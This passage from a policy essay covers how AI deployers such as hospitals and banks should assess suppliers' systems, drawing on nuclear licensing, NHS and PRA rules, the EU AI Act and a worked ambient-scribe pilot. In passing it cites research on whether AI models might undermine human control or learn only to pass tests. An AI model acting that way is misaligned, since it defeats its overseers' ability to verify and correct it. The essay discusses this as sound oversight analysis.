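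Readers cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to reveal where a redaction mattered to its findings, but readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. The same week, Anthropic stated in a filing for a planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had seen only METR's public report, thought the company had already crossed it.

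The exercise was worth doing because an outsider with the private report could show that the public one gave too firm an impression. In the Nimrod case, BAE Systems listed the open hazards in reports it gave to the Ministry of Defence, so a careful reader would have found them. By contrast, an AI deployer could read everything Anthropic published in August without seeing the company's doubts.

Earlier outside reviews had narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expected better terms in future. A deployer reading any outside review should first check what the reviewer could see and whether the company could block publication, because these terms determine how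 much the reviewer could have found.

Developers can also be wrong about their own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests, which the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but customers could not have discovered it from the earlier assurances.

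### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The hospital decides to use the tool, chooses which letters it drafts and who checks them, and has to answer to the patient who bleeds. The developer controls none of this. It is much like a reactor designer, who knows the machine far better than the licensee but does not run the site. Legal duties on deployers vary by country and trade, but the practical reason for keeping responsibility with the user is the same.

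A licensee can also set the terms of the work, which most deployers can't. The pump's owner could specify the fire analysis and send it back when it was wrong. A hospital can't do that with a system card, because the developer wrote it for everybody, before the hospital had decided what to use the model for. A national health service might persuade a supplier to give notice of changes or share extra test results, but a dental practice will have to accept the standard terms or do without the model.

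The developer has not written the deployer's safety case either, whereas BAE Systems wrote much of the Nimrod's. If a hospital relies on a system card, nobody has made a safety argument for that hospital, not even a contractor, and filing the card under "AI safety" may hide this.

Writing on AI safety cases has mostly been meant for developers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for developers to argue that their AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. As part of that argument, the developer has to justify its claims about how others will use the system, for instance that companies adapting a model will keep to the terms and conditions. The hospital's behaviour is therefore an assumption in the developer's argument, much as the grade of oil is in the argument for the pump. This doesn't help the hospital make its own argument, and if the hospital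 has never heard of the assumption, it may break it without knowing.

The science differs too. The licensee's fire engineer could check the consultant's burning time by hand because people have been measuring oil fires for a long time. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the tests. She is writing about loss of control, which is the hardest case, and counting wrong discharge letters is much easier.

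Nuclear sites need a licence, which ONR can withhold, as it did at first from Sizewell C. Some regulators oversee medical devices or banks' models, but organisations don't need a general licence before they first use AI, and nobody has to check beforehand whether their staff understand the tool. Britain has a few dozen licensed nuclear sites, all with professional engineers, while AI deployers include village schools and two-person law firms. If every AI deployer had to meet ONR's standard for an intelligent customer, most would have to stop using AI, even for uses that could do little harm.

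Some differences favour the deployer. A hospital can run 3,000 old cases through the letter tool and compare the results with what its doctors wrote, whereas a licensee can't repeatedly set fire to its pump room to see what happens. The hospital can also begin with one ward and stop if the letters are bad. The harm from one mistake will usually be far smaller than from a reactor accident, although a model that many hospitals use could repeat the mistake in all of them.

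The question nuclear inspectors asked in 1999, whether staff could still do the work themselves, also applies to a hospital that uses an AI tool for discharge letters. When the tool arrives, the doctors can still write the letters because they have been doing so already. Five years later, the ward may have hired junior doctors who have never written one unaided, and who may be worse at spotting what a letter has left out. The hospital could preserve the skill with little effort by having doctors write one letter in twenty themselves, which would also give it letters to compare with the tool's.

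### Sharing the expertise

Small deployers can't each employ an AI specialist, but they could share some. If 100 hospitals each spent 250 hours testing the letter tool, they would spend 25,000 hours in total. Suppose four-fifths of the work is the same everywhere, such as checking whether the tool confuses drugs with similar names. A shared team could do that part once, in 200 hours, and each hospital would spend 50 hours on its own charts and habits, for a total of 5,200 hours.

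Nuclear companies already do something similar, as Sizewell C did with its shared technical group. If the hospitals' shared team misses a problem, though, all 100 hospitals will miss it. It would be sensible for a few of them to repeat some of the common tests independently, and for all of them to report errors to the team.

Public testing bodies can supply a different kind of knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, a government body, tests leading models, chiefly for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks. It has specialists and access that no hospital could get. However, its tests examine what a model could do if misused, and a model might pass all of them and still misread a drug chart.

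### What an outside auditor can supply

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the White House. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 31 December each must have an internal team, and hire an outside auditor, to monitor the safety of its models. There is no penalty for missing the date, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

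Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they have settled the standards the auditors are supposed to apply.

Each auditor will also work for the company it audits. QinetiQ, the Ministry's independent adviser on the Nimrod, worked for the customer and still signed off reports it had not read. An AI developer's auditor does not work for the hospital that uses the system, and the developer may decide how much of the audit to publish. METR's experience suggests that a determined outsider can still be useful on those terms, as long as it can say what it had to leave out. Deployers should want auditors to have the same right.

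Cotra has a more basic objection. She thinks talk of auditing is premature because AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify. She would rather see outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies. Otherwise, developers could get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

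She is probably right about the large claims. But developers also make plain factual claims, such as that a certain filter was running on all their traffic, and an auditor can check those against the records. Such an audit might have found Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap much sooner. Deployers would benefit from these audits because they can't do them themselves.

For the letter tool, the work might divide like this:

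| Question | Who is best placed to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the developer run the tests it reported, and publish the bad results too? | The developer's outside auditor |
| Have the safeguards been running continuously? | The developer's outside auditor |
| Could the model help someone carry out a serious attack? | A public testing institute |
| How often does the tool misread typical drug charts? | A team that hospitals share |
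| Where do doctors on each ward record a stopped drug? | The hospital |
| Do doctors read the letters before signing them? | The hospital |
| Who would notice a wrong letter, and how soon? | The hospital |
| What happens if the tool changes or disappears overnight? | The hospital, with notice from the supplier |

None of the hospital's questions requires a computer science degree. A ward sister and a pharmacist could answer most of them in an afternoon, and the hospital would then know what it still had to find out before using the tool for real letters. A two-person law firm could do the same for a tool that drafts contracts. The firm would need to know which clauses could ruin a client and read those itself.

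## Rules that make AI deployers judge a supplier's system for themselves

Nobody checks whether a two-person law firm has assessed the tool that drafts its contracts, but hospitals in England and large British banks already have to follow rules about the systems they buy. The European Union (EU) will apply its own rules to high-risk uses of AI from December 2027. All of these rules leave the deployer responsible for how it uses a system, but they differ in how much the deployer has to find out for itself and in what happens if it doesn't.

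### Clinical safety officers in the NHS

NHS England, which leads the National Health Service in England, publishes two safety standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital trust or a family doctors' practice. The manufacturer and the organisation must each assess the clinical risks, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer.

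The manufacturer's safety case covers the product, and the user's covers how staff work with it, much like the two halves of a military aircraft's safety case.

According to SSLMCs, a local body for family doctors, the clinical safety officer must hold a professional registration and have training in DCB0160. The officer may know little about how a language model works, but can tell which mistakes in a patient's notes would do harm. A hospital that gave the job to its IT department would probably get someone who understands the model but can't tell which mistakes are harmful.

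NHS England has applied the standards to ambient scribes, which are AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires the deploying organisation to write a safety case and a hazard log, and to plan how it will monitor the tool. The organisation should ask the supplier for its DCB0129 safety case report and for evidence of how often the tool makes errors or omissions. Staff must approve the tool's output before anyone acts on it. The organisation must also collect and analyse its own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer's. These requirements also apply to trials, which can last up to four months.

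An organisation without the skills to do this can ask for help from its integrated care board, the NHS body that plans care for its area, or consult a national registry of suppliers. But the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their entries are complete and does not endorse them. A hospital that treated a listing as approval would repeat the Ministry of Defence's mistake with QinetiQ, when the ministry took a signature as proof that somebody had checked the work.

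Some ambient scribes also count as medical devices, which brings in a separate regulator. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, these include tools whose makers intend them to support diagnosis or treatment. A plain note-taker may not count, but if a doctor asks it what the patient's symptoms suggest and it answers, the doctor is using it for something that neither safety case covered. NHS England expects suppliers to build in safeguards against this and warns organisations that it can happen by accident.

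Health bodies need only "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Broadly, they have to take the standards seriously and need a good reason to depart from them. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, a guide for adopters last reviewed in January 2023, goes further and calls compliance legally required.

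Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. In July 2025 the law began to allow standards that organisations "must comply" with, and in February 2026 it began to allow standards that also bind IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the current versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160, which date from 2018. Its consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

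There is little hard evidence on how many organisations comply with the standards. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and they consistently thought current compliance checks were insufficient. They also found gaps on AI, interactions between complex systems, and monitoring after a system goes live. In January 2025, Mediformatica, a health news aggregator, carried a report that clinical safety officers had warned of a historical failure to comply, which could put patients at risk.

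Safety officers have an interest in stronger enforcement of rules that depend on them, but manufacturers also took part in the focus groups. The review gives no figures for compliance or for the number of patients the standards have protected.

Liability may put more pressure on a hospital than the standards do. SSLMCs reports that NHS England's position in June 2025 was that the organisation or individual clinician is liable for using an ambient scribe that does not meet NHS standards. Even with a compliant tool, a trust may have to pay if nobody can establish that the supplier was at fault, or if the supplier's cover is too small. Clinicians also stay professionally responsible for what the tool records for them, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, may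 check whether staff have been trained and how they report incidents.

### Bank rules for bought-in models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to value houses and to work out how much capital they need. Regulators call the danger of relying on a wrong or misused model "model risk", and their rules about it are much older than their rules about AI.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. Its five principles, in force since May 2024, cover models that a bank buys as well as those it builds, and AI models as well as older kinds. They require independent validation, in which people who did not build a model check whether it works. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the bank's whole system of managing model risk.

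A bank that uses a vendor's model has to satisfy itself that the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standards, according to Andrew Gadsden's *PRA SS1/23 and Third-Party AVMs*. Vendors may keep their trade secrets, but Deloitte's *From principle to practice* explains that the PRA expects the bank to get enough information to validate its own use of the model.

Suppose a lender buys a model that estimates house prices, and the vendor reports a typical error of 5% nationwide. The lender mostly finances old cottages, which are harder to value than houses on modern estates. It can check whether the 5% applies to its loans without seeing the vendor's code, by running the model on 500 cottages it has already lent against and comparing the estimates with surveyors' valuations. If the typical error is 14%, the lender can restrict the model to other houses or lend less against its estimates.

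The principles apply only to banks, building societies and designated investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA invites other firms to follow the principles voluntarily. Supervisors enforce them by examining firms, and the named manager is personally answerable for the system. But in April 2026 the PRA clarified that a firm does not have to meet the principles before it gets permission to use its own models. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) gives newly approved firms 12 months to comply.

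The PRA has also told banks where AI strains these arrangements. Its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* slides (2025) warn that developers often test models on clean data and then run them in messy conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic. Checks every six months may be too infrequent for a model that keeps adjusting itself to new data. The PRA suggested that banks have an approved fallback model ready and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. It also warned that popular methods for explaining which inputs drove a model's decision are likely to mislead. These points were the PRA's current thinking, not new rules, but Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials, told the Chancellor that the Bank intended to build on the principles in 2026.

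Many UK financial firms do not seem to know their bought-in AI well. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the results of a 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers were involved in 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to firms, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

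In the survey, 54% of firms named applying model risk principles to vendors' models as a difficulty. The survey does not show that banks are breaking the principles, because it went to many kinds of financial firm and each one rated its own knowledge. The Treasury has put Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle under the regulators' direct oversight, but only for the resilience of their services. A bank still has to check for itself whether a model running on those services gives good answers.

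American regulators describe the expertise more fully but demand less. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Without that standing, a junior analyst who finds a serious fault in a vendor's model may be unable to get it fixed. Either the bank's own staff or an outside firm may validate a vendor's product, and the bank should keep comparing the product's results with actual outcomes.

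But this is only guidance, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, because they consider both new and quickly changing.

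The exclusion makes some sense, because the guidance deals with models that produce numerical estimates, and a chatbot's answer is harder to score than an estimated house price. But it also leaves out some of the systems whose workings banks are least able to inspect. The agencies still expect banks to decide on suitable controls for them. The agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including these systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

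### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone tools in fields that, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Others are built into products that the EU already regulates for safety. The Act calls the company that supplies a system its "provider".

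Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how people should oversee it. Providers will not be free to choose what these instructions cover, as developers largely are with system cards.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private ones, including lenders that use AI to score credit, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental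 rights before first use.

An employer that buys a tool to rank job applicants will need a manager who understands the tool's limits and can overrule it. But the employer has no general duty to test whether the tool ranks its own applicants well before relying on it. If the provider tested the tool on graduates applying to large companies and the employer hires bricklayers, a careful manager might notice the mismatch in the instructions, but a less careful one could follow the instructions, review the rankings, and still miss it.

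None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones.

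### Who has to be competent

| Rules | Whose competence they require | Must the deployer test the system on its own work? | How authorities enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS standards | A clinical safety officer, who can judge harm to patients | For AI note-taking tools, it must do its own monitoring | Duty to "have regard to" them, inspections, liability after harm |
| PRA principles | Independent validators and a named senior manager | Yes, it must validate its own use | Supervision of larger banks |
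| US guidance | Experts able to challenge a model and get it changed | Yes, but an outside firm may do it | None for ignoring the guidance alone |
| EU AI Act | People able to oversee the system and stop it | Not explicitly, beyond monitoring it in use | Fines, from December 2027 at the earliest |

The PRA comes closest to making a deployer an intelligent customer, because a bank has to reach its own view of a vendor's model rather than rely on the vendor's alone. However, its principles apply to relatively few organisations. The NHS standards apply to even the smallest family practice, but NHS England has had little power to enforce them. The EU will have the strongest penalties but will require the narrowest kind of judgement. Its deployers need people who can supervise a system, which is a different skill from deciding whether the system was good enough to buy.

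### A hospital that checked 300 notes

In an invented example, a hospital wants an ambient scribe for its outpatient clinics and its emergency department. The maker reports serious errors in 1% of notes. The hospital expects to produce 2,000 notes a week, so about 20 would contain a serious error. It might reasonably accept that, since doctors read every note before signing it and also make mistakes when they write their own.

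Before the hospital chooses a tool, the clinical safety officer meets doctors from both departments to write down what they want from it. The tool will draft notes but not suggest diagnoses. They define a serious error as one that could change a patient's treatment if nobody corrected it, including omissions such as a missing allergy. This definition deserves a long discussion because the maker may count errors differently. If the maker counts only false statements, its 1% error rate leaves out every missing allergy.

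The contract needs some unusual terms. The hospital must be able to keep recordings long enough to check notes against them, and it has to tell patients that it keeps them. Every note should show which version of the tool wrote it. The maker has to give 30 days' notice of any change, and the hospital can switch the tool off at any time without penalty.

The hospital then runs a short pilot and picks 300 notes at random. Two clinicians compare each note with its recording, because a note that leaves out the allergy still reads well on its own. They check the drafts from before the doctors' corrections, because the maker measured those. The work takes 75 hours, at 15 minutes a note. They find 9 serious errors, compared with about 3 expected at the maker's rate. An error rate of 3% suggests about 60 serious errors a week.

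If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding 9 or more errors in 300 notes would be less than 1 in 250, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The hospital can be confident that its rate is higher than the maker's. The figure of 60 a week is much less certain, because a sample with 9 errors is compatible with anything from about 30 a week to about 110.

The maker may have been honest, because it may have tested the tool on clear recordings of two people in a quiet room. When the clinicians sort the errors by department, they find 6 of the 9 in the 100 emergency department notes, a rate of 6%, and 3 in the 200 outpatient notes, a rate of 1.5%. An emergency nurse could have predicted this, because curtains separate the beds there and the tool picks up relatives, ambulance crews and the patient in the next bay.

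Thirty of the patients spoke English as a second language, and none of their notes had a serious error. But with only 30 notes, the true rate of serious errors for these patients could still be nearly 10%. NHS England tells organisations to confirm that ambient scribes work for people with different accents, so the hospital checks another 200 notes from such patients before relying on the result.

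The hospital also has to find out what share of errors doctors catch, and the 9 errors it found are too few to measure that. So it puts 60 known errors into practice notes and asks doctors to review the notes at their usual speed. They catch 50. Doctors who know they are in an exercise probably concentrate harder than at the end of a long clinic, so the hospital treats this as the best case. If doctors miss at least one error in six, 60 errors a week in the drafts will leave at least 10 in patients' records.

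Using the tool only for outpatients would leave about 1,330 notes a week, with about 20 serious errors in the drafts and at least 3 in the records. The hospital should compare the errors in the records with those in notes that doctors write unaided. If the unaided notes also contain 3 a week, refusing the tool would not make patients safer. The clinical safety officer recommends outpatients only, and a named director accepts the remaining risk. The safety case records the reason for leaving out the emergency department, so that a new manager doesn't add it back next year to save money.

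### Watching the tool, and stopping it

Once the tool is in daily use, the hospital wants to know if it gets worse. Checking 100 notes a month would not help much. At a serious error rate of 1.5%, the hospital would find 1.5 serious errors a month on average, and 3 if the rate doubled, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 400 notes a month, the averages are 6 and 12. If the hospital investigates whenever it finds 10 or more, it can expect about one false alarm a year and has about a three in four chance of spotting a doubling within the first month.

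The hospital must be able to stop the tool easily, so it decides in advance who can switch it off, including at weekends, and makes sure that doctors can still write their own notes. It must also deal with faulty notes already in the records. If a fault ran for three weeks, about 4,000 notes might need rechecking, and the hospital can find them only because each one carries a version number.

In the spring, the maker announces an "improved" model. The hospital should ask:

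- Has the maker changed the language model, the speech recognition, or the instructions it gives the model?
- What recordings did it test the new version on, and which kinds of error became more common?
- Can the tool now do anything it couldn't do before, such as suggest a treatment? If so, it may have become a medical device.
- Can the hospital keep the old version until it has finished its own tests?

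Then the hospital runs its 200 saved outpatient recordings through the new version. The old version made 3 serious errors, all wrong doses, and the new one makes 2, both missing allergies. One fewer error is no evidence of improvement, and the new errors may be worse for this hospital because its doctors have spent six months learning to check the doses. It can still accept the update, but it has to warn the doctors first. The PRA advises banks to track minor changes to a model too, since several can add up to a large change that nobody approved.

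### Paperwork, and the burden on small users

People who have to follow rules like these often complain that the rules produce little but paperwork, and there is some evidence for this. The PRA found firms that had a policy of rating every AI model as at least medium complexity but listed some as low. NHS England is preparing templates for hazard logs and safety cases, which will help busy practices but also make it easy to fill in the blanks without thinking. Haddon-Cave found military safety cases written in much that way.

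Banks have a more technical objection. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026), firms told the Bank of England that compliance teams' traditional emphasis on understanding a model's inner workings was not tenable for complex AI. They also said AI suppliers still didn't understand regulated firms' obligations, which slowed negotiations. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) adds that differences between national rules were raising costs and slowing adoption.

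The firms are right about inner workings, since neither a bank nor the developer could explain every step inside a large language model. But the hospital didn't need to, because it learned what it needed from the errors it found by comparing notes with recordings. The Federal Reserve also accepts that, for the models its guidance covers, comparing one model with another may be more practical than examining a model's theory. A regulator who wants to avoid box-ticking could ask a deployer which errors it has found and what it did about them, since the deployer couldn't answer from a template.

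The burden of checking is a more serious objection. Checking 400 notes a month takes the hospital 100 hours. If the tool saves 3 minutes a note, it saves about 290 hours a month, so checking uses up roughly a third of the time saved. That is a lot, but probably still worthwhile for a tool that writes in medical records. The hospital could check fewer notes after a year of steady results, as long as the model hasn't changed.

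A family practice that writes 200 notes a week can't spend 75 hours on a pilot, but it could share the work with other practices, as hospitals could with the letter tool. If 50 practices each checked 10 notes, each would need two and a half hours, and their integrated care board could collect the results. The pooled figure would hide a problem at a single practice, such as a bad microphone, so each practice would still have to check whether its own errors had a local cause.

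Regulators have mostly tried to reduce the burden on small organisations by exempting them. The PRA's principles apply only to banks with their own capital models, and the American guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. This suits banking, where a large bank's bad model can do far more damage than a small one's, but it suits medicine less well, because an allergy missing from a patient's record is as dangerous in a village surgery as in a teaching hospital. NHS England's focus groups widely supported tiers of requirements based on risk instead, as already exist for medical devices. A practice could then use AI to draft its newsletter with hardly any checks, but would have to do more before letting it write in a patient's record.
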